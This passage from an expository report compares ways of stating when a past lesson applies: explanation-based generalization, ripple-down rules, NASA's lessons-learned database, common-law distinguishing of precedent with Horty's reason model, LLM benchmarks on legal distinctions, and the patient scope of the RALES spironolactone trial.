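2. If a column stores that quantity, the wanted rows are those with a value of *n* or more in the column.
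3. The condition `column >= n` returns exactly the rows with a value of *n* or more.

Together, these rules prove that `age >= 18` returns the right rows. The proof relies on the wording "at least" and on the column storing the quantity in question. It doesn't use the table's name, the day of the request or who made it, so the derived condition omits these details. The column and the number become variables because the rules hold for any column and any number. The derived condition is that the request is for at least *n* of some quantity and the column stores that quantity.

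This condition includes the request for orders worth at least 50 and excludes the request for people strictly above 18. The similarity measure with equal weights got both wrong, and the weight-learning method in the earlier example needed two failures to correct them. Here one success is enough because the theory already specifies which features matter.

The condition is still narrower than it could be, leaving out "18 or older" because the proof started from the words "at least". Mitchell and colleagues' method guarantees a sufficient condition but not a necessary one, and when a rule has alternatives, it keeps only the one the example satisfied. The stacking condition likewise leaves out sturdy lower objects. The age condition would be wider if the operationality criterion allowed the proof to start from "the request includes the threshold". A language model can usually check that fact,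 but a program that only searches for words can't.

### When the explanation is incomplete

A gap in the explanation can make the derived condition too broad. Suppose the system explains the correction from the test result alone: the right answer contained a person aged exactly 18, the query with `>` left that person out, and the query with `>=` included them. This is true but doesn't explain why the right answer contained that person. The words "at least" are therefore missing from the explanation, so they are dropped from the condition along with the name of the table.

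The remaining condition is that the right answer includes the boundary row. An agent can't check this on a new task because it doesn't yet know the right answer. If the system deletes the condition for that reason, the lesson applies whenever a query compares a column with a number, and the agent will misapply it to requests for a strict comparison. The explanation lacked the step that distinguished the source episode from the similar one.

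A complete proof can also rest on a false assumption. The stacking condition assumes that an end table weighs 5. If a table weighs only 3 and is fragile, a box that weighs 4 satisfies the condition but is not safe to put on it. In the database example, the theory might assume that a column called `age` stores completed years. The proof would then also succeed for a database that counts years of life, where `>=` is wrong.

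Mitchell and colleagues point out that methods based on similarity can't justify their generalizations, whereas theirs produces a justification along with each condition. This is an advantage because a person can read the proof and look for a weak step. But the proof is only as reliable as the theory, and the condition doesn't show which of its clauses depend on a default.

### Adding exceptions after mistakes

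Many subjects have no theory that could support such proofs, and experts may be unable to supply one. In 1990, Paul Compton and R. Jansen argued that experts never explain how they reach a conclusion. UNSW's *Ripple Down Rules*, an annotated list of papers, summarizes their argument as saying that experts instead justify the conclusion as correct in a particular context. On this view, it is better to show an expert a case where a rule went wrong and ask what makes that case different than to ask for all the rule's conditions in advance.

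The *ripple-down rules* method stores each rule with the case that prompted it. When the system gives a wrong conclusion, the expert supplies the right one, and the system lists the differences between the new case and the case stored with the rule that failed. The expert picks one or more differences that justify the new conclusion. These become the condition of an exception, which the system attaches to the old rule without changing its wording.

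Suppose the first rule is to use `>=` whenever a request sets a lower limit, and the stored case is a request for people aged at least 18. Somebody then asks for people strictly above 18. The rule gives `>=`, which is wrong. The table, column and number match the stored case, so the only difference the system lists is that the new request excludes the limit. The expert chooses this difference as the condition for an exception that gives `>`.

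Later, somebody asks for club members aged at least 18, and the club's database counts years of life. The request doesn't exclude the limit, so the first exception doesn't apply and the system again gives `>=`. This time it lists two differences from the stored case, the name of the table and the meaning of the column. The expert picks the meaning of the column. After the two corrections, the tree looks like this:

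- **Rule 1.** If the request sets a lower limit, use `>=`. Stored case: people aged at least 18.
  - **Rule 2.** Except if the request excludes the limit itself, use `>`. Stored case: people strictly above 18.
  - **Rule 3.** Except if the column counts years of life, use `>`. Stored case: club members aged at least 18.

The system tries Rule 3 only when Rule 1 holds and Rule 2 does not, so adding Rule 3 can't affect strict requests. It also leaves the answer for people aged at least 18 unchanged, because the expert had to choose a condition that is false for that stored case. This makes corrections much safer than in an ordinary set of rules, where changing one rule can alter the conclusions of many others.

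An expert can still choose badly from the list of differences. The table's name also separates the club's request from the stored case, so the system would have accepted it as the condition. The exception would then not apply in any other database that counts years of life, and it would wrongly cover other columns in the club's table. An expert may choose any difference that separates the two cases, but courts have less freedom when they narrow an earlier ruling.

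The tree can also give a wrong answer for a new combination of conditions. Suppose somebody asks for club members strictly above 18. Rules 1 and 2 hold, so the system uses `> 18`. But this database records a member who is exactly 18 as 19, so the result wrongly includes that member. The correct condition is `> 19`. The expert has already explained years of life to the system, but that correction is in Rule 3, which the system doesn't check for strict requests. Someone has to add it again as an exception to Rule 2. Keeping corrections local protects the old answers, but it can mean recording the same fact in several places.

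### Ripple-down rules in pathology laboratories

Compton and his colleagues developed ripple-down rules for medical laboratories, where an expert system reads test results and writes a comment for the patient's doctor. *Ripple down rules* (Compton, Edwards and colleagues, 1992) describes this as the most successful area for medical expert systems, but one where acquiring and maintaining the knowledge were still major problems. The method lets pathologists do this work themselves as they check reports.

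*Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (Compton, Peters and colleagues, 2006) describes a laboratory that used the method to add more than 16,000 rules over 29 months. The system interpreted about 6 million cases in that time, so the laboratory added roughly one rule for every 375 cases. This is good evidence that busy experts will write conditions for years if the work is easy enough. The rate does not measure accuracy, because pathologists add a rule only after they notice a poor comment or decide to cover a new kind of case. A low rate of corrections could mean that the system made few mistakes or that people overlooked them.

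The method depends on somebody noticing, so it would help if the system could point out the cases that need checking. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* (1996) aims for a system that recognizes when a case is beyond its competence and asks for help. One way to approach this is to compare a new case with the stored cases behind a rule. If all of those involve completed years, a request about years of life is unusual for that rule, and the system could ask the expert to check its answer even though no exception exists yet. This works only if the case description includes the meaning of the column.

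### Comparing the three methods

The methods differ in where the work falls and in what they do with an unfamiliar situation:

| | Lessons-learned format | Explanation-based generalization | Ripple-down rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the condition | The person who had the experience, with analysts | A program | An expert in the subject |
| When | After the project | After one success | After a mistake that someone notices |
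| Evidence | Experience and judgement | A proof from a domain theory | The difference between two cases |
| Main cost | Turning each lesson into questions and answers | Building the theory | Checking conclusions and correcting them |
| Unfamiliar situation | Shows the lesson if enough conditions match | Applies the lesson only if the whole condition holds | Uses the last rule that holds |

Explanation-based generalization takes the least work to add a lesson if a good theory already exists, but the most if someone has to build the theory first. It is also the least likely of the three to apply a lesson in an unfamiliar situation, because every clause of the condition must hold. The lessons-learned format needs no theory, but Aha and colleagues acknowledge that identifying the conditions of each lesson takes considerable work. Ripple-down rules spread the work over time and limit it to situations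 that actually occur.

The years-of-life column shows the main weakness of writing conditions in advance. The author of a lesson might never have seen such a column, and a theory might assume that none exists. Ripple-down rules don't require anyone to foresee it, but the system usually has to give a wrong answer before someone adds the exception. That is acceptable for a laboratory comment that a pathologist checks before it goes out. In an evacuation, the first mistake may kill people, so the conditions are worth writing beforehand, even if some turn out to be wrong.

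### Why lessons-learned systems went unused

One objection is that people neither fill in such fields nor consult them, and NASA's experience supports it. The agency required managers to review past lessons and submit new ones, and it ran a database for this called the Lessons Learned Information System. In 2001, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits US government agencies for Congress, surveyed 192 NASA managers who oversaw about 240 programs and projects (*Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process*, 2001).

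The full results appear in GAO's *NASA: Better Mechanisms Needed for Sharing Lessons Learned* (2002). Before the survey, 27% of the managers did not know the database existed. In the previous two years, 43% had submitted no lesson and 23% had submitted one. Nextgov's *Fundamental weaknesses exist in how NASA program and project managers collect and share lessons learned* (2001) reports that only 17.5% of respondents had ever applied a lesson from the database.

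Some of the reasons had nothing to do with the format of the lessons. Managers told GAO that they had no time and that admitting a mistake could hurt their careers. Money didn't reliably produce lessons either. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) found that between 2008 and 2010, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory received $70,000 for this work and contributed 35 lessons, while the Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 and contributed five, although some of Glenn's money paid for activities across the agency.

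Other complaints were about scope. In GAO's survey, 58% of managers said they couldn't retrieve the right lesson at the right time, and 53% found lessons useful less than a quarter of the time. One manager complained of having to "weed through all the irrelevant lessons" to find the few good ones. An official reported that going through the database of some 900 lessons took about two weeks, which is about five minutes per lesson over ten working days. NASA required a lesson to be "applicable", but defined this as identifying a specific design, process or decision that prevents failures or reinforces a good result, so a lesson could qualify without stating when it applies.

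NASA later improved the search function, but the complaints persisted. For the 2012 review, the Inspector General surveyed the managers of 28 space projects and found that 16 had used the database and 12 had contributed to it. Managers who had not used it called it outdated, hard to use and irrelevant to their projects.

This record is evidence against databases that people have to search on their own initiative. It is weaker evidence against written conditions, because NASA managers never had lessons with checkable conditions that appeared while they were making a decision. The pathology laboratory is a counterexample to the claim that people won't write conditions, since its experts wrote thousands when they were shown a wrong or missing comment and a list of differences to choose from. It is less certain whether people follow lessons that appear in their planning tool. When Althoff and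 Weber (2006) reviewed this approach in *Knowledge management in case-based reasoning*, their evidence for its benefit was still the simulated evacuation, which had no human users.

Career fears don't affect software agents, and a program can make them read their lessons before every task, but those lessons can still go out of date. According to GAO, NASA kept lessons in its database indefinitely and didn't review them for relevance after adding them. NASA counted how often people searched the system but not how often they applied a lesson, so it couldn't tell which lessons still worked.

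## How courts distinguish a precedent

Common-law courts, such as those in England and the United States, must decide how far an old decision applies whenever a lawyer cites one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains, a court follows a precedent because the new case is the same as the old one, and reasons by analogy when the two are only similar. No two disputes are identical, so "the same" has to mean the same in every respect that matters.

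### Three promises within a family

In 1916 a British official named Balfour returned to his post in Ceylon while his wife stayed in England on her doctor's advice. He promised her £30 a month. The marriage later broke down and she sued for the money. In *Balfour v Balfour* (1919), the Court of Appeal held that she couldn't enforce the promise, because a husband and wife who make such an arrangement don't intend it to have legal consequences. The legal ground for a court's decision is called its *ratio decidendi*, and only this part of a judgment binds later courts.

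In *Jones v Padavatton* (1969), a mother promised her daughter an allowance if the daughter gave up her job in Washington and trained as a barrister in London. The two later fell out, and a majority of the judges held that this family arrangement was not a contract either.

In *Merritt v Merritt* (1970), as in *Balfour*, a wife sought to enforce an agreement with her husband. After Mr Merritt left his wife for another woman, the couple agreed that he would pay her £40 a month and she would pay off the mortgage. He signed a note promising to transfer the house to her once she had done so, but when she had paid, he refused. The Court of Appeal normally has to follow its own decisions, so the judges weren't free to reject *Balfour*. They awarded Mrs Merritt the house by *distinguishing* the earlier case, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters. The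 Merritts had separated when they made their agreement, whereas the Balfours had been on good terms. People who are separating bargain carefully and expect to hold each other to the result.

Distinguishing a precedent is different from overruling it, which takes away its authority altogether. After *Merritt*, *Balfour* still governed couples who lived together happily. In this report's terms for lessons, the court in *Merritt* recognized a look-alike and recorded an exception.

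### Raz's two limits

In 1979 the legal philosopher Joseph Raz described two limits on this power. A court that distinguishes a precedent may change the earlier rule only by adding a condition, and the narrowed rule must still justify the earlier result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* restates the second limit by saying that a court may not narrow a ratio in a way that implies the earlier case was wrongly decided.

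Suppose the rule in *Balfour* is that an agreement between spouses about maintenance is not a contract. In *Merritt*, the court added the condition that the spouses are on good terms when they make the agreement. The Balfours were on good terms, so Mrs Balfour would still lose under the narrowed rule. A court couldn't add the condition that the sum is below £20 a month, because Mr Balfour promised £30 and the rule would no longer cover his case. A court also couldn't replace the rule with "an unwritten agreement is not a contract", because that drops the condition that the parties are married and would apply to ordinary business agreements.

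These two limits still allow some arbitrary distinctions. The condition "unless the spouses made their agreement in a car" satisfies both, because the Balfours did not make theirs in a car. It is arbitrary because sitting in a car is no reason to treat a promise as more binding. A theory of precedent therefore also has to explain which differences count as reasons.

### A rule, a result or a ranking of reasons

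Larry Alexander, an American legal theorist, holds that a precedent records a rule, which later courts must apply wherever its conditions are met, even if they dislike the result. He regards distinguishing as partial overruling, because a rule that judges may rewrite when they disagree with it would not constrain them. His view makes the law predictable, but it fits poorly with what courts do. Trial judges have no power to overrule a higher court, yet they routinely distinguish its decisions. Alexander can reply that they shouldn't, but that would make his account more a proposal for reform than a description of the practice.

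On the result view, a precedent records who won and on what facts. It binds a later court when the new facts are at least as strong for the side that won. Lawyers call this an argument *a fortiori*. If a wife loses even though her husband put his promise in writing, a wife in the same position with only a spoken promise must lose too. Alexander objects that this requires a way to compare the strength of two cases. Judges who disagree about what matters will also disagree about which case is stronger.

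Grant Lamond and John Horty hold that a precedent records how the court ranked the reasons on each side. For Lamond, the ratio identifies the features of the case that were sufficient reason for the result, given all the other facts. The decision doesn't settle what a court should do when the facts differ, so a later court must either follow the precedent or distinguish it. Horty developed a formal version in which the court ranks the winning reason above everything the losing side had in its favour.

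Lamond presents his account as an alternative to rules, but McBride (2018) argues in *No Reasons* that its core gives the same results as Raz's account, and that Lamond needs several contestable assumptions to reach them. If McBride is right, Lamond and Raz agree about when judges may distinguish a case but disagree about what judges are doing when they distinguish one.

### Factors in HYPO and CATO

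Reasons are easier to compare when they come from a fixed list. In the 1980s, Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley developed HYPO, a program that argues trade secret cases, in which a company (the plaintiff) accuses a rival or former employee (the defendant) of misusing its confidential information. HYPO describes a case by *dimensions*, which can vary in degree, such as how many outsiders the plaintiff had told the secret.

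Vincent Aleven and Ashley followed it in the 1990s with CATO, which taught law students to argue from cases. CATO uses 26 *factors*, typical fact patterns that are either present or absent and that favour one side. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) lists them all. One favours a plaintiff who took security measures, and another favours the defendant if anyone could have learned the secret by taking the product apart. A separate factor covers a defendant who actually took it apart.

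Both programs generate arguments in three steps. One side cites a precedent that resembles the new case and has the outcome it wants. The opponent distinguishes that precedent and cites another with the opposite outcome. The first side then distinguishes the opponent's precedent. In CATO, a *distinction* is a difference that makes the new case weaker than the precedent for the side that won the precedent. The new case either lacks a factor that helped that side or has a new factor against it. Other differences make the new case stronger for that side, so they are no reason to depart from the precedent.

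HYPO and CATO produce the arguments that good lawyers on each side might make, but they don't determine when a precedent leaves the court no choice. Horty's models address that question.

### Horty's reason model, step by step

The model needs four pieces of information about a precedent: which side won, the set $F_W$ of factors that favoured the winner, the set $F_L$ that favoured the loser, and the reason $R$, which consists of the factors in $F_W$ that the court relied on. The decision shows that $R$ outweighs $F_L$. Adding factors for the winner can't weaken the winner's position, and removing factors for the loser can't strengthen the loser's, so any set of factors that contains $R$ also outweighs any set drawn only from $F_L$.

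A later court may decide as it likes, provided that its own ranking doesn't contradict the existing ones. Let $G_W$ be the factors in the new case that favour the side that won the precedent, and $G_L$ the factors that favour the other side. If the earlier decisions are consistent with each other, a precedent binds the later court exactly when

$$R \subseteq G_W \quad \text{and} \quad G_L \subseteq F_L.$$

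In words, the whole reason is present again, and the other side has nothing new. Horty's version of the result model replaces $R$ with $F_W$, so every factor that favoured the winner must be present again:

$$F_W \subseteq G_W \quad \text{and} \quad G_L \subseteq F_L.$$

Suppose a court has decided a case with these three factors:

- $p_1$, for the plaintiff: the defendant obtained the information by deception;
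- $p_2$, for the plaintiff: the plaintiff took security measures;
- $d_1$, for the defendant: the plaintiff had disclosed the information to outsiders.

The court found for the plaintiff because of the deception, so $R = \{p_1\}$, $F_W = \{p_1, p_2\}$ and $F_L = \{d_1\}$. The decision ranks $\{p_1\}$ above $\{d_1\}$.

**A new case with $p_1$ and $d_1$.** This plaintiff took no security measures.

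1. The reason is present, since $\{p_1\} \subseteq \{p_1\}$.
2. The defendant has nothing new, since $\{d_1\} \subseteq \{d_1\}$.
3. Under the reason model, the court must find for the plaintiff. A decision for the defendant could rest only on $d_1$, which would rank $\{d_1\}$ above $\{p_1\}$ and contradict the precedent.
4. Under the result model, the court is free, because $\{p_1, p_2\} \not\subseteq \{p_1\}$. The plaintiff's case is weaker than the one that succeeded before.

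**A new case with $p_1$, $p_2$, $d_1$ and $d_2$.** Here $d_2$ means that anyone could have learned the secret by taking the product apart.

1. Both of the plaintiff's factors are present, so the new case meets the first requirement of each model.
2. The defendant has something new, since $\{d_1, d_2\} \not\subseteq \{d_1\}$.
3. The court is free under both models. The earlier court never weighed $d_2$, so its decision doesn't rank the deception above it.

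Suppose the court uses this freedom to find for the defendant because of $d_2$. It has then distinguished the precedent, and its decision adds a ranking of $\{d_2\}$ above $\{p_1, p_2\}$, which is consistent with the old ranking of $\{p_1\}$ above $\{d_1\}$. The court couldn't have given $d_1$ alone as its reason, because the precedent already ranks every set that contains $p_1$ above $\{d_1\}$.

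The new ranking binds later courts in their turn:

| Factors in a later case | Before the court distinguished the precedent | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| $p_1, d_1$ | Plaintiff must win | Plaintiff must win |
| $p_1, p_2, d_2$ | Free | Defendant must win |
| $p_1, d_1, d_2$ | Free | Defendant must win |
| $p_1, p_2, p_3, d_2$ | Free | Free |

In the last row, $p_3$ is another factor for the plaintiff. It gives a later court grounds to distinguish the second decision, just as $d_2$ gave grounds to distinguish the original precedent.

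How much a court settles depends on the reason it gives. If the court had relied on $d_1$ and $d_2$ together, a later court facing $p_1$, $p_2$ and $d_2$ would still be free to decide for either side. The court could instead have extended the precedent by finding for the plaintiff because of $p_1$. That decision would have ranked $\{p_1\}$ above $\{d_1, d_2\}$, and a defendant who deceived the plaintiff could no longer win because of $d_2$ unless another new factor also favored the defendant.

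The example also satisfies Raz's limits. The court narrowed the original rule, "if the defendant used deception, the plaintiff wins", by adding the condition "and nobody could have learned the secret by taking the product apart". The original case did not contain $d_2$, so the narrowed rule still gives the right result there. Adding "and the plaintiff had not disclosed the information" would have reversed that result. Horty proved that narrowing rules within these limits always permits the same decisions as respecting the rankings.

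For a stored lesson, $R$ works like a set of use conditions, and $F_L$ lists the adverse facts despite which the lesson has already held. An agent with both could abstain when it meets a new adverse fact, even if nobody has written an exception for that fact. It would also miss more valid applications, because it would abstain even when the new fact turns out to be harmless. The result model is stricter still, since it requires every favourable circumstance of the source episode to recur.

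### Objections to the reason model

The model treats the court's reason as given, but later courts often reinterpret what an earlier court decided. The three judges in *Balfour* wrote separate judgments. Lord Justice Atkin relied on the couple's lack of intention to make a contract, which is how later courts read the case. Lord Justice Duke emphasized that Mrs Balfour had given nothing in return for the promise. Suppose a wife who is on good terms with her husband gives up a job in exchange for an allowance. *Balfour* applies to her if the reason was the lack of intention, but not if it was that the wife gave nothing in return, because this wife gave up her job.

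In the trade-secret example, replacing $p_1$ with $p_2$ as the reason would free the court in the case with $p_1$ and $d_1$, and bind it in a case with $p_2$ and $d_1$. A defender of the model can reply that such reinterpretation is limited because the reason must come from $F_W$, so any new case that contains all of $F_W$ also contains the reason. Wherever the result model binds a court, then, the reason model binds it too, under every possible reading of the reason. A court that doubts the stated reason can fall back on the result model, though it would then follow the precedent less often. The philosopher Adam Rigoni has adapted the reason model so that one case can have several reasons.

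A second difficulty is that somebody has to identify the factors before comparing cases. Neither model determines whether a password on a shared drive counts as a security measure. Horty can reply that a theory of precedent only has to explain what follows once a court has answered that question. He and others have also extended the models to dimensions, so that a password can count as weaker protection than a locked room.

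That reply leaves a gap for anyone applying the model to lessons. As with ripple-down rules, an agent using the model would skip the age correction for a column that counts years of life only if its description of the request included the column's meaning. It is unclear whether any list of factors can be complete, which is a problem for every kind of written condition.

Precedents in real collections also contradict each other. Suppose another court, unaware of the deception precedent, decided a case with $p_1$ and $d_1$ for the defendant because of $d_1$. The deception precedent ranks $\{p_1\}$ above $\{d_1\}$, and this decision ranks $\{d_1\}$ above $\{p_1\}$. Horty's original definition compels a decision for one side if a decision for the other would leave the collection inconsistent. Since this collection stays inconsistent whichever way a court decides, the definition compels every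 court to find for both sides, even in a dispute that involves neither factor.

Ilaria Canavotto has studied a version that avoids this result by requiring only that a new decision create no new conflict. A court deciding a case with $p_1$ and $d_1$ can then find for either side, because the precedents already conflict on that comparison. If the case also has $p_2$, the court must still find for the plaintiff. A decision for the defendant because of $d_1$ would rank $\{d_1\}$ above $\{p_1, p_2\}$, which no earlier court has done and which contradicts the deception precedent. One mistaken decision therefore frees later courts only on the point in dispute. This matters for agents too, because a memory built from thousands of separate tasks is likely to contain contradictory lessons.

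### How well language models find the differences that matter

Programs such as CATO needed experts to encode every case by hand. Ashley (2026), in *Employing LLMs and GenAI to Model Case-based Legal Argumentation*, writes that language models have replaced such systems, but that factors and the old patterns of argument can still guide prompts. Researchers have also used factors to test the models, because a program can compute the right answer.

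*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on pairs of invented trade-secret cases with four factors each. There were three tasks, each with 253 pairs. The simplest was to list every distinction, in CATO's sense, between the new case and the precedent, and all six models scored 100%. Under the result model, a precedent binds exactly when there are no distinctions, so even language models from 2025 could apply this rule without error to short lists of factors.

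The harder tasks were about which distinctions are *significant*. CATO links factors to broader concerns, such as whether the defendant had notice that the information was confidential. A lawyer can emphasize a distinction if nothing in the other case supports the same concern, and downplay it if a different factor in the other case does. A lawyer may be able to do both, because one factor can support several concerns. A distinction is significant if a lawyer can emphasize but not downplay it.

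In the researchers' example, the plaintiff in the precedent had taken no security measures and lost. The new plaintiff also took none and had waived confidentiality, but the new defendant knew that the information was confidential. That knowledge is a significant distinction because nothing in the precedent showed that the earlier defendant had notice. The waiver doesn't count as a distinction because it only strengthens the defendant's side, which won the earlier case.

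The models had to judge a single distinction in one task and find all the significant ones in the other. The scores are percentages of fully correct answers:

| Model | Judge one distinction | Find all significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.09 | 23.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.77 | 21.74 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 78.66 | 33.99 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.08 | 22.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.82 | 11.46 |
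| Qwen3, without reasoning | 30.04 | 0.00 |

The scoring explains part of the drop, since it marked a whole answer wrong if one item in the list was wrong. It could explain nearly all of the drop for Qwen3 with reasoning, because a model that judges each distinction correctly 79% of the time would get four in a row right about 38% of the time. GPT-5's drop is too large for the scoring to explain. At 92% per distinction, it should have got even eight in a row right about half the time, if the distinctions were as hard as those in the single-distinction task. Something about doing the whole analysis at once made it less accurate. In one answer the researchers examined, gpt-oss-120b treated the fact that the two products were identical as significant. It had overlooked that the precedent's defendant used invasive techniques, which supported the same broader issue.

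Zhang and colleagues also report that models consistently write longer reasoning for answers they get wrong. Most of the models did, but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote slightly more for its correct answers in both tasks. Difficult cases probably cause both long reasoning and mistakes, so the pattern isn't evidence that longer reasoning does harm. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. The researchers' rule-based program solves every case exactly, so a system could use a language model to identify the factors and ordinary code to do the comparison.

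An earlier experiment tested whether models use the differences between cases when they argue. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to write three-step arguments like HYPO's from a new case and two precedents, with about 12 factors each. In the 60 sets where an argument was possible, the models rarely invented a factor, but they mentioned only 42% to 85% of the factors they were given. Some omissions are harmless, because a good lawyer doesn't recite every fact, but in others the model missed a useful argument. One model, for example, failed to point out that the new plaintiff had put confidentiality restrictions on its disclosures, unlike the plaintiff in the precedent it was distinguishing.

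In another 30 sets, the new case had no factor in common with either precedent, and the models were told to stop and say so. GPT-4o did this in 87% of the sets, the next best model in 57%, and three models never did. When models failed to stop, they mostly described the cases accurately but argued from them anyway, seldom inventing facts. One DeepSeek reasoning model wrote that it should stop if there were no common factors, then claimed to have found some.

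*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports a similar problem with choosing legal authority. When the authority a court had relied on was missing from a list of candidates, most generative models still picked a candidate, some more than 80% of the time. Models that return a calibrated probability for each option did better, and the most cautious of them picked a candidate less than a third of the time. Adding such a model as a check halved the number of wrong citations from the strongest generative model tested.

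These experiments mostly start from factors or candidates that somebody has already listed. To test whether models recognize factors in prose, Zhang and Ashley trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of three small models as they processed passages about business disputes. The classifiers detected all 26 CATO factors almost perfectly. But a classifier that only counted words and word pairs did about as well, so the result doesn't show that the activations encode the legal idea behind the wording. The passages were also much easier than a real judgment, because another model had written them in two to four sentences each, usually around a single factor.

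The most recent evidence comes from ordinary customer requests, where nobody has extracted any factors. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, took 65 requests for refunds, repairs and similar benefits under nine companies' and agencies' policies. They chose close calls, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. In one, the hot water in a rented flat ran out after ten minutes. The model saw each request with three past cases, which were near-copies with details changed so that the policy clearly called for approval or for denial. The researchers then varied the decisions recorded for those cases. DeepSeek approved 51.5% of requests when it saw no past cases, and these percentages when it did:

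| Decision recorded for the past cases | Past facts call for approval | Past facts call for denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40.0 | 76.7 |
| None shown | 34.6 | 58.5 |
| Denied | 6.4 | 32.1 |

The right-hand column shows a failure to distinguish. If an earlier guest was refused a refund because the shower sprayed slightly to one side, that is a weak reason to refuse a guest who has run out of hot water. Labelling such weak cases "denied" cut DeepSeek's approvals from 58.5% to 32.1%. Across both columns, changing the labels from "denied" to "approved" raised approvals by 39 points. The effect fell to 22 points when the instructions warned that past decisions might be wrong and said that decisions should follow the written criteria. It was about 6 points, too small to detect reliably, when the past cases were variants of a different request. The labels therefore had the most influence when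 the past cases most closely resembled the new request, which is also when a misleading resemblance does the most harm.

Yao and colleagues showed the same near-copies to two stronger models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and detected no pull towards the recorded decisions. But the facts of the past cases still affected both models, as well as the four other Claude and GPT models in the test. When the models read the cases without the decisions, approval rates for all six were 13 to 41 points lower after cases that deserved approval than after cases that deserved denial. The models may have noticed what the new request lacked, which is part of distinguishing a case. Or a strong example may have made the new request look weak, whether or not the difference mattered under the policy.

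A comparison with human judgement suggests that past cases often made the models' decisions worse. Three people judged 40 of the requests from the policy alone and reached a clear consensus on 39. Without past cases, GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with them 94.9% of the time. When a keyword search supplied similar cases that had been correctly decided and accurately recorded, agreement fell by 15 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 20 points for Claude Opus 5.5. The human answers are open to dispute, because the policies did not directly settle most of these requests.

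## Which patients a clinical guideline covers

Guideline writers must state in advance which patients their recommendations cover, whereas a court can decide how far a precedent extends when the next dispute arrives. Guideline writers start with better records than judges do, because a clinical trial specifies exactly which patients it accepts.

### From the trial to the patient

A patient is *eligible* for a trial if they meet all of its entry criteria and none of its exclusion criteria. The Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES), published in 1999, tested the drug spironolactone in patients with severe heart failure. Spironolactone makes the kidneys retain potassium, and too much potassium in the blood, or *hyperkalaemia*, can stop the heart. RALES therefore excluded people whose potassium was above 5.0 mmol/l. It also excluded people with more than 2.5 mg/dl of creatinine, a waste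 product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly.

In the patients who took part, the drug cut the risk of death by 30%, according to *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*, a review of common worries about heart failure drugs. Severe hyperkalaemia occurred in 14 patients on the drug (2%) and 10 on placebo (1%), a difference small enough to be due to chance. Pooled trials of this class of drugs, with more than 16,000 patients, show that the risk is real. In those trials, 9.3% of patients on a drug developed hyperkalaemia, against 4.3% on placebo, according to *Hyperkalemia*, a review of the condition.

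A guideline panel turns results like these into a recommendation for a named population, such as adults with severe heart failure. A *contraindication* is a reason to withhold the treatment from someone in that population, and so an exception to the recommendation. A doctor must then decide whether to treat one patient, who may have two other illnesses and no blood test from the past year. The scope can widen at each step. A panel may name the illness in the recommendation but put the kidney limits in a table, and a busy doctor may remember only that the drug saves lives in heart failure.

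An exclusion criterion may mean only that a treatment hasn't been tested in certain patients, whereas a contraindication records a judgement that it would harm them. RALES can't show whether spironolactone helps patients with a creatinine of 3.0 mg/dl, because it included none. A later trial, TOPCAT, gives some idea of the balance between benefit and harm for patients with poor kidney function, although it studied a different kind of heart failure. *Hyperkalemia in heart failure* cites an analysis of TOPCAT patients in the Americas whose kidneys filtered less than 45 ml of blood a minute, about half the healthy rate. For every 100 of them treated, doctors could expect to prevent nine of the events that the trial was designed to prevent, but 27 patients would have to stop the drug because of hyperkalaemia. A strict contraindication would protect those 27 patients, but the nine events would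 no longer be prevented.

Many guideline panels use a system called GRADE to rate their confidence in the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and the panel lowers the rating for any of five kinds of weakness. One is *indirectness*, which means the trials differ from the panel's question in their patients, the treatment, the alternative they compared it with or the outcomes they measured.

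Doctors later extended spironolactone, for example, to people with milder heart failure, assuming it would help them as much as eplerenone, a related drug that had done well in such patients. Neither trial directly tests this recommendation, because RALES studied spironolactone in sicker patients and the trial in milder heart failure studied eplerenone. A panel that thinks either difference matters can lower its confidence by one level, or by two if the difference is large.

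Under GRADE's guidance, panels should lower the rating for evidence from different patients only if they have a compelling reason to expect a substantially different effect. Otherwise almost any recommendation for people over 80 would lose a level. This leaves a lot to the panel's judgement. Causal theories of when a result carries over to a new population try to replace that judgement with explicit assumptions. The rating also applies to the recommendation as a whole, so a doctor can tell from it that the evidence came from other people, but not which patients that is a problem for.

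### What happened after RALES

Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues (2004), in *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study*, measured how doctors in Ontario responded to the trial. They linked prescription claims to hospital admissions for more than 1.3 million people aged 66 or over, from 1994 to 2001. They concentrated on patients who had recently been in hospital for heart failure and were taking ACE inhibitors, a standard treatment that can also raise potassium. The rates changed as follows:

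| Per 1,000 of these patients | 1994 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone prescriptions | 34 | 149 |
| Hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Deaths associated with hyperkalaemia | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Prescriptions jumped immediately after RALES appeared. The researchers estimated that 2001 had 560 more admissions for hyperkalaemia (95% confidence interval 285 to 754) and 73 more deaths in hospital (27 to 120) than otherwise expected.

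The study found no significant fall in readmissions for heart failure or in deaths from all causes. This is weaker evidence against the drug than it looks. Prescriptions rose by about 115 per 1,000 patients. If each went to a different patient at average risk, and the drug cut those patients' risk of death by 30%, deaths in the whole group would have fallen by only about 3.5%, which a study of this kind could easily miss. The harm was easier to see because hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia had been rare.

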